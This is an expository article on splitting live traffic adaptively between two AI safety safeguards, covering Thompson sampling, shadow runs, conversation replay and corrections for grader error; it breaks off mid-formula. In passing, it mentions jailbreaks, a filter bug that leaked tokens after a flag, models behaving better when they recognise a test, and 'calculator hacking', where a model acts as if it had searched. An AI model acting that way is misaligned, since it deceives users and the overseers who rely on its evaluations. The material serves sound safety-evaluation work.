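# Adaptive traffic allocation between two safety mitigations during a staged rollout

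## What an adaptive split between two safeguards is

An adaptive split is an experiment in which a developer randomly divides an AI system's traffic between two safeguards and adjusts the proportions as results come in. A safeguard here means any measure that lowers the chance of a harmful output, such as a classifier that blocks responses, a system prompt (instructions the model receives before each conversation), or a version of the model trained for safety. The method comes from medical statistics and the mathematics of "bandit" problems, which involve choosing repeatedly between options of unknown quality.

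Suppose a developer's chatbot runs behind safeguard A, which lets 2 harmful outputs reach the user in every 10,000 conversations. The proposed safeguard B would let through 1. The developer doesn't know either of these hypothetical rates and can only count the harmful outputs that get through. Every 10,000 conversations that stay on A produce, on average, one harmful output that B would have prevented. But if B were actually worse, moving all traffic to it on a hunch would let more harmful outputs through and leave no traffic on A for comparison. To learn which safeguard is better, the developer therefore has to send some conversations through each, including the worse one.

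### The terms, with numbers

An adaptive split is usually used during a staged rollout, which Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023) describe in *Balancing Risk and Reward* as a sequence of A/B tests (randomised experiments) in which the proportion of users on the new version changes until the company either launches it fully or drops it. Apple's App Store, for instance, lets developers release a new version gradually over seven days on a fixed schedule. Staging a rollout limits the damage a faulty version can do. If B has a bug that lets through 20 harmful outputs per 10,000 conversations, and it starts with only 1,000 conversations, it will let through 2 harmful outputs on average, compared with 0.2 for A. The drawback is that a good new version takes longer to reach everyone.

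A fixed schedule like this sets the shares by date, and outcomes affect them only if someone halts the release, so the split is not yet adaptive.

Each safeguard, together with the traffic assigned to it, forms one arm of the experiment. An arm's allocation share is the probability that a new conversation goes to it, and an equal split fixes both shares at 50%. Suppose the developer runs an equal split over 470,000 conversations, so that each arm gets 235,000. At the assumed harmful-output rates, A's arm produces 47 harmful outputs on average and B's arm produces 23.5, for a total of 70.5. If B had handled every conversation, the average total would have been 47. The difference of 23.5 is the number of extra harmful outputs the experiment allowed compared with using only the better safeguard. The bandit literature calls this quantity regret.

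The developer accepts those 23.5 harmful outputs to gain power, the probability that the final test detects a difference of a stated size when the difference exists. An equal split of 470,000 conversations has about 80% power to detect a difference between rates of 2 and 1 per 10,000, by the usual normal approximation. That figure assumes a two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate, meaning that if the two safeguards were equally good, the test would still declare a difference one time in twenty. With only 200,000 conversations, the extra harmful outputs fall to 10, but power falls to about 45%, so the developer would be more likely than not to miss a safeguard that halves the harm.

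Li and colleagues' name for the point at which half the population has the new version is the "max-power stage". An adaptive split moves away from that point on purpose. The statistical term for it is response-adaptive randomisation, and Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, give a compact definition. Let $a_{k,i}=1$ if unit $i$ (a patient there, a conversation here) goes to arm $k$. The allocation share is then

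$$\pi_{k,i} = \Pr(a_{k,i}=1 \mid \text{all earlier assignments and outcomes}).$$

Under an equal split, $\pi_{k,i}$ stays at one half regardless of the record. Under response-adaptive randomisation, it changes with the record but never reaches zero for either arm, because Robertson and colleagues reserve the term for rules that keep every assignment random. If the shares in the example averaged 70% for B and 30% for A over the 470,000 conversations, A would handle 141,000 of them and the extra harmful outputs would drop from 23.5 to about 14. There would also be only 28 harmful outputs from which to judge A, instead of 47.

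### One turn of the cycle

In practice the developer works in batches. Most of the statistical literature assumes that each outcome is in before the next patient arrives, as Robertson and colleagues note, but the same rules work for groups and for delayed results. With batches of 100,000 conversations, one turn goes like this:

1. **Assign.** Nothing is known yet, so a random draw sends each conversation to A or B with a probability of 50%. An initial period of equal split like this is a burn-in.
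2. **Observe.** The system logs what reached the user in each conversation, and which safeguard was in force.
3. **Label.** A grader, either a person or another model, marks each output as harmful or not. Say the count is 10 harmful outputs among A's 50,000 conversations and 5 among B's, which is what the true rates predict on average.
4. **Update the shares.** Under Thompson sampling, one of the oldest rules, B's new share equals the current probability that B is the better safeguard. With counts of 10 and 5, and no initial preference for either, that probability is about 90%. A developer who clips the shares, say between 30% and 70%, would stop at 70%.
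5. **Repeat** with the next batch at the new shares.

Without clipping, the second batch would contain about 11 harmful outputs on average, compared with 15 under an equal split. But A would receive only about 10,000 of the 100,000 conversations, with about 2 harmful outputs among them, so the developer would learn very little more about A from that batch.

At these rates, there is about a 7% chance that B, the better safeguard, shows more harmful outputs than A in the first batch. If that happens, the rule sends more than half of the second batch to A. Later batches tend to correct the mistake, but this can take a while because harmful outputs are so rare.

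### Three aims that call for different rules

Whether 90% was the right share for B depends on what the developer wants from the experiment. Robertson and colleagues consider several ways to classify the rules, such as Bayesian or frequentist and parametric or nonparametric, and conclude that classifying them by objective is probably the most helpful for explaining why their performance differs so starkly. For two safeguards, there are at least three objectives to distinguish.

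**Least harm during the test.** The developer wants as few harmful outputs as possible in the experiment's conversations, and values learning only if it helps achieve that. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, posed the problem as tossing two coins of unknown bias and winning a dollar for every head. He stressed that it involves "no terminal decision", because the player never has to estimate the difference between the coins or test whether one exists. A rule for this aim quickly shifts traffic towards the mitigation that appears better, and the natural measure of its performance is the number of extra harmful outputs.

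**Most power.** Robbins set a different problem beside the coins, in which the experimenter wants the most precise estimate of the difference between two populations from a fixed total of observations. If the standard deviations are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and the sample sizes $n_1$ and $n_2$, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{n_2},$$

and it is smallest when $n_1/n_2=\sigma_1/\sigma_2$. The noisier population gets more of the sample. For a rare yes-or-no outcome the standard deviation is close to the square root of the rate, so in the running example the best ratio is $\sqrt{2}$ to 1 in favour of A. About 59% of the traffic would go to the *worse* safeguard.

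This problem is also known in medicine. Statisticians call the power-maximising split Neyman allocation. Robertson and colleagues point out that when the two success probabilities add up to more than 1, it sends more patients to the treatment that works less well, which they call "clearly an ethical problem". Two safeguards that each succeed in more than 99.9% of conversations always meet this condition. In the example, the 59% share lowers the variance by only about 3% compared with an equal split, so a developer who wants power can stay at 50/50 and lose almost none. Any tilt towards B reduces harm but moves the allocation further from the most powerful split.

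**Fastest correct choice.** A developer may also want to identify the better safeguard with a given confidence after as few conversations as possible, so the total is no longer fixed in advance. Bandit researchers call this best-arm identification. *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) contains a small example from AI safety, in which the arms are the labels that a language model might give to a message and each call to the model is one draw. The algorithm looks for the most probable label in as few calls as it can. If the budget runs out before the answer is clear enough, it passes the case to a more specialised reviewer. Robbins credits the older idea of stopping early chiefly to Abraham Wald's wartime work on sequential analysis, and says that a well-chosen plan can reduce the average sample size considerably.

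Ending the test sooner can also reduce harm, because the chatbot keeps serving users while the test runs. If it handles 100,000 conversations a day, an equal split produces 5 extra harmful outputs each day, so a test that reaches the right answer a week sooner avoids 35. But Robertson and colleagues cite an argument that a longer adaptive trial, enlarged to keep its power, may do more good across everyone who will ever need the treatment, including patients treated after the trial. So "least harm" is ambiguous until the developer specifies whether it means harm to users in the test or to all future users.

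Some rules combine the aims, for example by minimising the number of failures at a fixed level of power. Someone still has to decide how much power is enough.

### Where the method comes from

The idea is about ninety years old. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, Thompson (1933) argued that there could be no objection to using data, "however meagre", to guide action that must be taken before more data can come in. He proposed giving each treatment a share of patients that reflects the current probability that it is the better one. In *On the Theory of Apportionment*, Thompson (1935) simulated the rule by hand, using a triangular tray of ball bearings, some of them dulled. After each shake, the order in which the balls lined up gave him the next assignment. He then drew an outcome at a failure rate he had chosen beforehand, added a ball and shook again.

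The box did well at steering trials away from the worse treatment. When one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time, four runs of 40 trials sent 5, 9, 7 and 5 trials to the worse treatment, where an equal split would have sent 20. With failure rates of 75% and 50%, two runs of 100 trials sent it 23 and 14. These results don't carry over directly to safeguards, because Thompson's worse treatment failed at least a quarter of the time, so he learned something from every few trials. In the running example, an equal split produces one harmful output in roughly 6,700 conversations, and after 100 conversations the shares would almost certainly still be 50/50.

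Robbins brought the problem to mathematicians. One of his rules is to stay with the same coin after a head and switch after a tail. In the long run, this loses at most about 17 cents a toss compared with always using the better coin, while picking a coin at random and keeping it can lose 50 cents. He also proved that there are rules whose average loss per toss approaches zero as the number of tosses grows. In 1969 Zelen applied the stay-or-switch idea to clinical trials under the name "play the winner", and found that it tends to place more patients on the better treatment.

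Since then, the method has become much more common in machine learning than in clinical trials. Robertson and colleagues describe the uptake of Thompson sampling in machine learning as "incredibly high" and say it has substantially improved the performance of the systems that use it. In clinical trials, they say, response-adaptive randomisation remains "rare and debated", and some trial statisticians advise against it outright.

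### What AI developers are known to do

AI developers have tested safeguards on real traffic and published the results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a shadow run of Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety measures. In a shadow run, a safeguard processes live traffic without affecting users. The new system flagged 0.05% of the traffic, compared with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025. Published accounts also describe replays, in which a developer uses a new model or safeguard to regenerate responses to past conversations, and phased access, in which a limited group gets a new system first.

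A search of research preprints from mid-2025 onwards found no report by an AI laboratory of an adaptive split between two safeguards on live traffic. The search did not cover news reports or the laboratories' own websites, and a company could run such splits routinely without writing about them, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that laboratories don't use them.

Several research papers describe something close to an adaptive split between two safeguards. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) uses an optimisation program to search through combinations of system prompts and content filters around a fixed model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, and finds good ones substantially faster than a grid search does. The method is adaptive and concerns safeguards, but the paper is a small proof of concept for tuning a configuration, with no users to divide between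 arms. *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* (2025) treats handling a stream of incoming queries as a bandit problem, but it chooses which language models to deploy and which of them should answer each query, within a long-term cost budget.

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) is probably the closest work in method. It uses Thompson sampling to choose the next test prompt and extends the approach to comparing two systems. Adaptive allocation reduced uncertainty faster than cycling through the prompts in order on every dataset except JBB, a set of jailbreak prompts. A greedy rule, which does not explore for its own sake, did slightly better than Thompson sampling. These results are encouraging for evaluation budgets, where a badly chosen prompt wastes one model call, but a badly chosen split of live traffic exposes users to the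 weaker safeguard.

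## Deciding whether live traffic has to be split

A developer can often compare A and B without letting B affect users, either by running B in shadow or by replaying old conversations under it. Neither method needs an allocation rule. A filter that passes or blocks text can run in shadow, because the model writes the same text with or without it. A new system prompt or a retrained model changes what the model writes, so the developer has to replay old conversations to get new responses to judge.

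### Shadow runs

The 0.05% flag rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* comes from a month of shadow running on traffic to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. If the system had been live, each flag would have caused a refusal, so at most 5 in 10,000 queries would have been refused needlessly, even if every flag was wrong.

The comparison with the earlier system's 0.38% probably makes the improvement look larger than it is. Sharma and colleagues obtained that figure from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 conversations. The figure is the rise in refusals over an unguarded model, for a filter that covered chemical weapons and ran on older models. A conversation can also contain several queries, which raises a per-conversation rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also gives a rate of 0.073% for Anthropic's own version of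 the earlier design. The new filters cut refusals by about a third compared with that figure, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one (0.038% and 0.036%).

None of these numbers measures missed harm. A filter that never flags anything has a flag rate of zero and stops nothing, so Anthropic tested for missed harm separately by having people attack the system. By contrast, an early prototype by Sharma and colleagues held up well against attackers but refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A shadow run is enough to reject a filter like that before it refuses any user's request.

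Shadow runs also catch ordinary bugs. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with tools). On the monitor's first production run, a rule meant to detect boilerplate text fired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately share. In enforcing mode, the false alarm would have recurred every day. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without firing. This is limited evidence that the monitor works well. A monitor that still raised a false alarm about every nine days would have about a 5% chance of going 26 days without one, and a monitor that missed real problems would also not fire.

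A shadow run doesn't test the blocking mechanism. In Sharma and colleagues' trials with outside attackers, one apparent breakthrough came from an implementation error that let up to 128 tokens (word fragments) through after the filter had flagged the output. A shadow run would not have revealed this error, because the filter can't stop anything in shadow. Shadow results also go out of date. According to *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a deployed classifier's verdicts get worse as usage changes and adversaries adapt.

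### Counting only the disagreements

To compare how much harm A and B miss, the developer can run both on the same exchanges and have a grader read only those that exactly one of them flagged. If the output is harmful, the safeguard that didn't flag it missed it. If it is harmless, the safeguard that flagged it would have wrongly refused the user. The grader never sees harmful outputs that both safeguards missed, but these add equally to both totals, so they cancel out of the difference. The developer therefore learns the difference in missed harm between A and B, but not how much harm either one misses in total.

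This keeps the grading small. If each filter flagged 0.05% of 235,000 exchanges, the grader would have at most 235 disagreements to read.

The usual test for such data is McNemar's, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Let $b$ be the number of harmful outputs that only A missed, and $c$ the number that only B missed. If the two safeguards are equally good, each of these disagreements is like the toss of a fair coin, and the statistic

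$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With $b=47$ and $c=24$ it comes to about 7.5, so the developer would conclude that B misses less. When there are only a handful of disagreements, it's safer to work out the coin-toss probabilities exactly.

The number of exchanges this takes depends on how much A's and B's misses overlap. In the running example, A has 2 misses per 10,000 and B has 1, and each conversation is treated here as a single exchange. If A and B miss independently, the paired test needs about 235,000 exchanges for 80% power. That is half the 470,000 needed for a live equal split, because every exchange tests both safeguards. If all of B's misses are also A's misses, about 79,000 exchanges are enough. The developer would then expect 7.9 harmful outputs that only A missed and none that only B missed. A result of six to nil is already significant,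 since six tosses of a fair coin all land the same way about 3% of the time, but five to nil is not.

Most real pairs should fall between these two figures. A filter can miss only harmful outputs, so two filters' misses overlap more often than chance would predict, even when the filters have nothing in common. Suppose the model writes 10 harmful outputs per 10,000 exchanges, and A lets through 20% of them while B independently lets through 10%. The overall miss rates are still 2 and 1 per 10,000 exchanges, but the test now needs about 204,000 exchanges.

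Filters built in the same way probably overlap more. Anthropic's researchers compared how different classifiers scored roughly 7,000 exchanges from attack testing. Two classifiers fine-tuned from language models ranked the exchanges more similarly than did one of them and a probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations. Rankings of deliberate attacks are only indirect evidence about misses in ordinary traffic, but they suggest that the saving is largest when B is an upgraded version of A.

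A shadow run still allows extra harm if B is the better safeguard, because everyone stays on A during the run. The table compares the designs at 80% power. Its last column swaps the two rates, so that B lets through 2 harmful outputs per 10,000 and A lets through 1.

| Design | Conversations needed | Extra harmful outputs if B is better | Extra harmful outputs if B is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live equal split | 470,000 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
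| Shadow run, independent misses | 235,000 | 23.5 | 0 |
| Shadow run, one safeguard's misses all within the other's | 79,000 | 7.9 | 0 |

If the two mitigations' misses are independent and B is better, the shadow run allows exactly as many extra harmful outputs as the live split, but in half the time. The developer gains protection in case B turns out to be worse.

A streaming filter, such as Sharma and colleagues' output filter, scores the response token by token and halts it once the score passes a threshold. If A is a streaming filter, B receives only the text generated before the halt, and may appear to miss something it would have flagged a sentence later. To avoid this bias, the developer can let the model finish the halted response without showing it to the user, and give B the whole text.

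### Replaying old conversations

The largest published test of replay comes from OpenAI, which calls its method deployment simulation (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The team drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each conversation off after that message, and had the candidate model write the next response. Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, checked each new response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about tools. After the release, GPT-5 Thinking also checked live traffic, so the team could score its forecasts.

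The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The sample left out Enterprise and API traffic, conversations with file attachments, and users who hadn't agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A safeguard meant mainly for business customers would need its own replay.

The team registered its predictions for one of the four models, GPT-5.4. It filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed a revised set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

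The best-known result covers 13 cases in which the live rate of a type of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold. In 12 of them (92%), replay correctly forecast whether the rate would rise or fall. OpenAI's existing test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in 7 (54%). The cases come from three releases, and for GPT-5.4 alone, replay was right in 4 of 4 cases and the existing test in 2. Three of the existing test's six errors were on extremist content, where it found no unsafe responses from either model and so predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16. Replay looks better, but the number of cases is small.

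Forecasts of the rate itself were rougher. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 7 or 15. A few errors were far larger. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, the replay forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the live rate was 35.2. In the registered test, the forecasts also showed no overall advantage over assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor ($p = 0.66$). Many rates had barely changed between the two models, which made that assumption hard to improve on.

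A 1.5-fold error could hide much of the difference between A and B if the developer compared B's replay with A's live record. It's better to replay both, since many of the simulation's flaws will affect both in the same direction. In Williams and colleagues' data, GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 56.0 per 100,000 responses live but 37.6 in replay, and GPT-5.4's replayed rate was 36.5. Comparing GPT-5.4's replayed rate with GPT-5.2's live rate suggests a fall of about a third, while comparing the two replayed rates suggests almost no change. GPT-5.4's live rate was 63.4, slightly higher than GPT-5.2's, so comparing the replayed rates came much closer.

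Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect that the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the live one, and say they have since dealt with it.

Agents are harder to replay, because their tools depend on files and websites that keep changing, and an unreleased agent with real access could do damage during the test. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 internal coding sessions. They then showed a GPT-5.4 judge pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. At first, the judge picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had the original session,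 the matching version of the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access, the judge picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

Replay also has an advantage when B is a safety-trained model that might behave better once it recognises a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% for real conversations and at least 98.9% for conventional test sets.

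Very rare harms still can't be measured this way. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. The harm rates in the running example are well above this if each conversation has one response, but with ten responses per conversation, B's rate would be about 1 in 100,000 messages, only twice the limit. A live split wouldn't solve this, since distinguishing 2 harmful outputs per 10 million conversations from 1 would take about 470 million conversations, split equally. For harms that rare, the developer has to rely on deliberate attacks and other targeted tests.

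A developer with no traffic of its own can start from public conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 chats from WildChat, a dataset collected in 2023 and 2024, and predicted live rates at OpenAI to within about threefold on average. They point out that a sample of that size has a 95% chance of containing at least one case if the true rate is 3 per 100,000. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected with agents, so this method mainly suits ordinary chat.

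### What only a live split can show

In a shadow run, users respond to A throughout. In a replay like OpenAI's, the conversation stops after one new response, and an older model wrote everything before it. Neither method can show what people do when they encounter B. Suppose B refuses a request that A would have answered in part. Some users will drop the subject, while others will rephrase until something gets through, and the harmful-output rate per conversation depends on the proportion who do each. The developer also can't tell from A's logs whether people will find B so irritating that they leave.

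Long conversations raise a similar problem, because a safeguard that changes the third response also changes what the user writes next. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replaying a single response may miss this, but in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. That is some evidence that the effect is small for the behaviours they tracked, but weaker evidence for a safeguard designed to work over many turns, such as one that gradually steers a user in distress towards help.

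A third reason for caution is that attackers can't adapt to a safeguard they have never encountered. People wrote the attacks in the logs against A, so B may well look stronger in shadow testing or replay than it will after a few weeks of public use. A live split lets attackers probe B, although a short one may end before they have learned much.

### A decision procedure

1. **Choose the offline test.** If B only judges text, run it in shadow and grade its disagreements with A. If B changes what the model writes, replay both safeguards on the same recent conversations.
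2. **Stop if B fails.** If B misses more harm than A or refuses far too much, drop it or fix it before any user meets it.
3. **Check that the harm is common enough to count.** If the offline tests turn up almost no harmful outputs, use targeted attacks to compare the safeguards. A live split would run into the same shortage.
4. **Ask what could still reverse the result.** If B looks better and neither users' reactions, long conversations nor adapting attackers could plausibly change that, release B in stages without an experiment, and watch for faults such as a block that fires too late.
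5. **Otherwise, split live traffic.** Write down beforehand which of those doubts the split is meant to settle. If the worry is that users will rephrase their way past B, for example, the developer should assign whole conversations, or whole users, and count every attempt.

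## Measuring harmful outputs and working out how many are needed

Before splitting any traffic, the developer has to write down what counts as a harmful output, who decides, and how many harmful outputs the comparison needs. That number depends heavily on the definition and on who applies it. In the running example, using a grader that seems excellent increases the required traffic almost tenfold.

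### Choosing what to count

The developer can count harm per message, per conversation or per account, and published measurements differ in what they count. Williams and colleagues graded only the last response in each conversation, while the attack testing in *Constitutional Classifiers++* counted queries. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) counts views on the image-sharing platform Pinterest, so a post that a million people see has a million times the weight of a post that one person sees.

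The choice of unit can change the result. Suppose A and B both let through one harmful output per 10,000 conversations, but B's refusals make people rephrase, so the average conversation grows from 10 messages to 12. B looks 17% safer per message, although just as many harmful outputs reach users. Counting conversations avoids this problem unless people react to a refusal by opening a new conversation, in which case it's better to count accounts. But then someone who extracts 50 harmful outputs counts the same as someone who gets one.

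Severity needs a written rule too. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a language model wrote a checklist of key information for each dangerous question, and a response counted as harmful if it met at least half as many items as the answer from a model without safeguards. Under a rule like this, harmfulness depends on the information a response gives away, so an alarming tone alone isn't enough.

A single total can hide important differences between failures. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (Pandey, Dang and colleagues, 2020) describes how Microsoft's cloud service Azure used to track the total time that customers' virtual machines were down. A fault that caused many short reboots barely changed this total, even though it ruined the service for customers running games, so Azure switched to counting interruptions per machine-year. A count of harmful outputs has the opposite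 weakness of ignoring severity, because a crude insult adds as much to it as usable weapons instructions.

There are rarely enough severe outputs to solve this problem by counting them separately. In the running example, if one harmful output in twenty is severe, comparing severe outputs alone requires about 9.1 million conversations. The developer will usually have to base the test on all harmful outputs, read every severe one, and use targeted attacks to learn whether B is weaker against the worst requests.

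The second outcome to record is needless refusals. A safeguard that blocks every response has a harmful-output rate of zero, and an allocation rule based only on harm would send it as much traffic as the limits allow. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) distinguish "residual risk", the chance that a guardrail passes harmful content, from "usability loss", which covers blocked harmless content and added delay. They argue that reducing residual risk always worsens usability or answer quality. The paper comes from Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails and tested its own product alongside its competitors'. The argument applies better to changing one filter's threshold than to replacing the filter, since a better-trained filter can make fewer errors of both kinds.

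Needless refusals are usually common enough to compare quickly. If A needlessly refuses 5 conversations in 10,000 and B refuses 10, about 91,000 conversations are enough for 80% power, a fifth of what the harm comparison needs. The developer can set a ceiling for B's needless refusals in advance and drop B early if B exceeds it.

### Labelling the conversations

The grader must not be A or B. If B is a filter and also grades the outputs, every output it passes counts as harmless, so its measured harmful-output rate is zero by definition.

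Experiments at Pinterest suggest a subtler version of this problem can occur. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports on two filters that each removed content with a high classifier score. The team measured each filter's effect using separate labels from a language model and, again, using an estimate built from the same classifier's scores. The score-based estimates showed reductions of 27.0% and 36.0% in the targeted content, while the separate labels showed 19.4% and 23.5%. Xu and colleagues treat this as agreement, because both methods found significant reductions of broadly similar size. But both score-based estimates were higher, as one would expect when a filter removes exactly the content that the classifier can detect. Two cases could be chance, but using a separate grader avoids this possible bias.

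The grader should also stay the same throughout the test and have no information about which arm an output came from. Williams and colleagues froze their grader prompts before measuring anything. Dobi and colleagues keep the grading model at a fixed version where they can, since the effect of an update could be mistaken for a change in harm.

#### Sampling by suspicion

A language model can grade every conversation, but human graders need a sample. If conversations are chosen uniformly at random, the graders will spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. Giving suspicious conversations a higher chance of selection is more efficient. To correct for the uneven sampling, each sampled conversation is weighted by $1/p$ in the estimate, where $p$ is its probability of selection.

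Suppose 80% of harmful outputs fall in the 1% of conversations that some score ranks as most suspicious. A's arm has 235,000 conversations, with 47 harmful outputs on average. The graders read the whole top 1% and a random tenth of the rest, about 25,600 conversations in total. A harmful output from the top group counts once, and one from the rest counts ten times. The estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of about 11.5. Reading 25,600 conversations chosen at random would give a standard deviation of about 21, and reading all 235,000 would give about 7.

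Dobi and colleagues sample this way every day, using the risk scores of Pinterest's enforcement models to choose what to label but never as labels. In three policy areas, the method raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8. Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise, because a violating item with a low score then gets a very large weight. In their simulation, weighting selection by the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but weighting it by the score's fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than weighting by the score itself. Every conversation also needs some chance of selection, or the estimate will omit harm that the score misses.

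The suspicion score shouldn't come from either safeguard. If safeguard B supplied it, nearly all of B's misses would fall in the low-suspicion group, where graders read only one conversation in ten. The estimate would still be right on average, but its standard deviation for B's arm would be about 15 instead of 8.

#### Waiting for labels

Dobi and colleagues report that human review took days to weeks, while their language model labels a day's sample in under 24 hours. Delay matters more in an adaptive split than in a fixed one. At 100,000 conversations a day, a three-day delay keeps the latest 300,000 conversations out of the record at all times, which is about two-thirds of the number the whole comparison needs.

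A delay can also bias the shares. If harmful outputs take longer to confirm than harmless ones, the newest conversations look safer than they are. An adaptive rule sends most of the newest traffic to whichever arm is ahead, so that arm's harm rate is underestimated more than the other's. To prevent this, the developer can leave each batch out of both the harm count and the conversation count until the graders have finished it.

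### What grader errors do to the comparison

Let $\theta$ be the true harmful-output rate, $r$ the share of harmful conversations that the grader catches (its sensitivity), and $f$ the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. The grader then reports a rate of

$$p = r\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta).$$

Suppose a grader catches 90% of harm and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. Per 10,000 conversations in A's arm, it flags 1.8 harmful ones and about 10 harmless ones, for a measured rate of 11.8. In B's arm, the measured rate is 10.9. The measured ratio is therefore 1.08 to 1, although the true ratio is 2 to 1, and nearly nine in ten flags are false. These errors raise the number of conversations needed to detect the difference with 80% power from 455,000 to about 4.4 million.

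False flags account for almost all of the increase in the number of conversations needed. A grader that caught 90% of harm and raised no false flags would need only 505,000 conversations. Dobi and colleagues make the same point about rare violations in general, and they prioritise minimising false flags when tuning their grader's instructions, as long as the grader still catches enough violations.

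#### The standard correction

Solving the equation above for $\theta$ gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p-f}{r-f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. For A, the correction gives $(11.8-10)/0.899$, or 2 harmful outputs per 10,000, which is the true rate.

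The correction removes the bias but doesn't restore the lost power. It multiplies both the measured difference between A and B and its random error by $1/(r-f)$, so the developer still needs 4.4 million conversations.

The correction also requires a very precise value of $f$. If the developer believed that $f$ was 0.11% when it was really 0.10%, the corrected rates would be 0.9 per 10,000 for A and slightly below zero for B. Estimating $f$ to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 380,000 harmless conversations with human labels. Ordinary calibration sets are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a classifier that matches similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, using a calibration set with 94 dissimilar pairs. Even if the classifier made no errors on those 94 pairs, its false-flag rate could still be about 3%.

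The calibration sample must also be representative. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) warns that a sample that oversamples high-scoring items misrepresents how scores behave in ordinary traffic unless the developer reweights it. Dobi and colleagues therefore send human reviewers a subsample drawn with the same known probabilities as the main sample. Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once $f$ reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the running example, $f$ makes up 85% of A's measured rate and 92% of B's.

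#### Errors that differ between the arms

If the grader makes the same errors in both arms, a wrong value of $f$ largely cancels out of the difference between A and B. The comparison is much less reliable when the errors differ. Suppose B is a system prompt that makes the model explain its refusals, and the explanations mention weapons often enough to raise the false-flag rate in B's arm from 0.10% to 0.11%. B's measured rate is then 11.9 per 10,000 and A's is 11.8, so B looks slightly worse even though it is the better safeguard.

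Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data when he compared two language models' accuracy on exam questions, using other language models as graders. He measured each grader's quality with Youden's $J$, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where specificity is $1-f$. $J$ is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one grader had a $J$ of 0.18 for the first model's answers and 0.53 for the second's. When Fiedler corrected both models' biology results with the same error rates, his estimate was confident but in the wrong direction.

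He recommends measuring $J$ separately for each model, and a developer should do the same for each arm. For rare harms, the developer also has to compare $f$ with the harm rate, because most of a grader's flags can be false even when $J$ is high. This is true of the grader in the running example, which has a $J$ of about 0.9.

#### Human review of the flags

The most practical remedy is to have people check everything that the automatic grader flags. In 505,000 conversations, it would flag about 570, of which 68 would be harmful. If the reviewers make no mistakes, checking those 570 outputs removes the need for about 3.9 million extra conversations. Review would still work if they made some mistakes. Wrongly confirming 2% of the false flags, for example, would add about 10 false cases to the 68 real ones.

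Reviewers who read only flagged outputs never see what the grader missed. Suppose B is twice as safe as A, but the grader catches 90% of the harmful outputs in A's arm and only 70% in B's. B would then look 2.6 times as safe. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations would help little, because 10,000 of them would contain about 0.15 missed cases on average. The developer can instead collect known harmful outputs produced under each safeguard, for example from attack testing, and mix them into the grader's queue to see how many it catches.

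### How many harmful outputs an equal split needs

What follows assumes accurate labels. Since harmful outputs are rare, the number in each arm approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare and independent events. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the expected numbers in the two arms. The probability of seeing exactly $a$ in A's arm and $b$ in B's arm is

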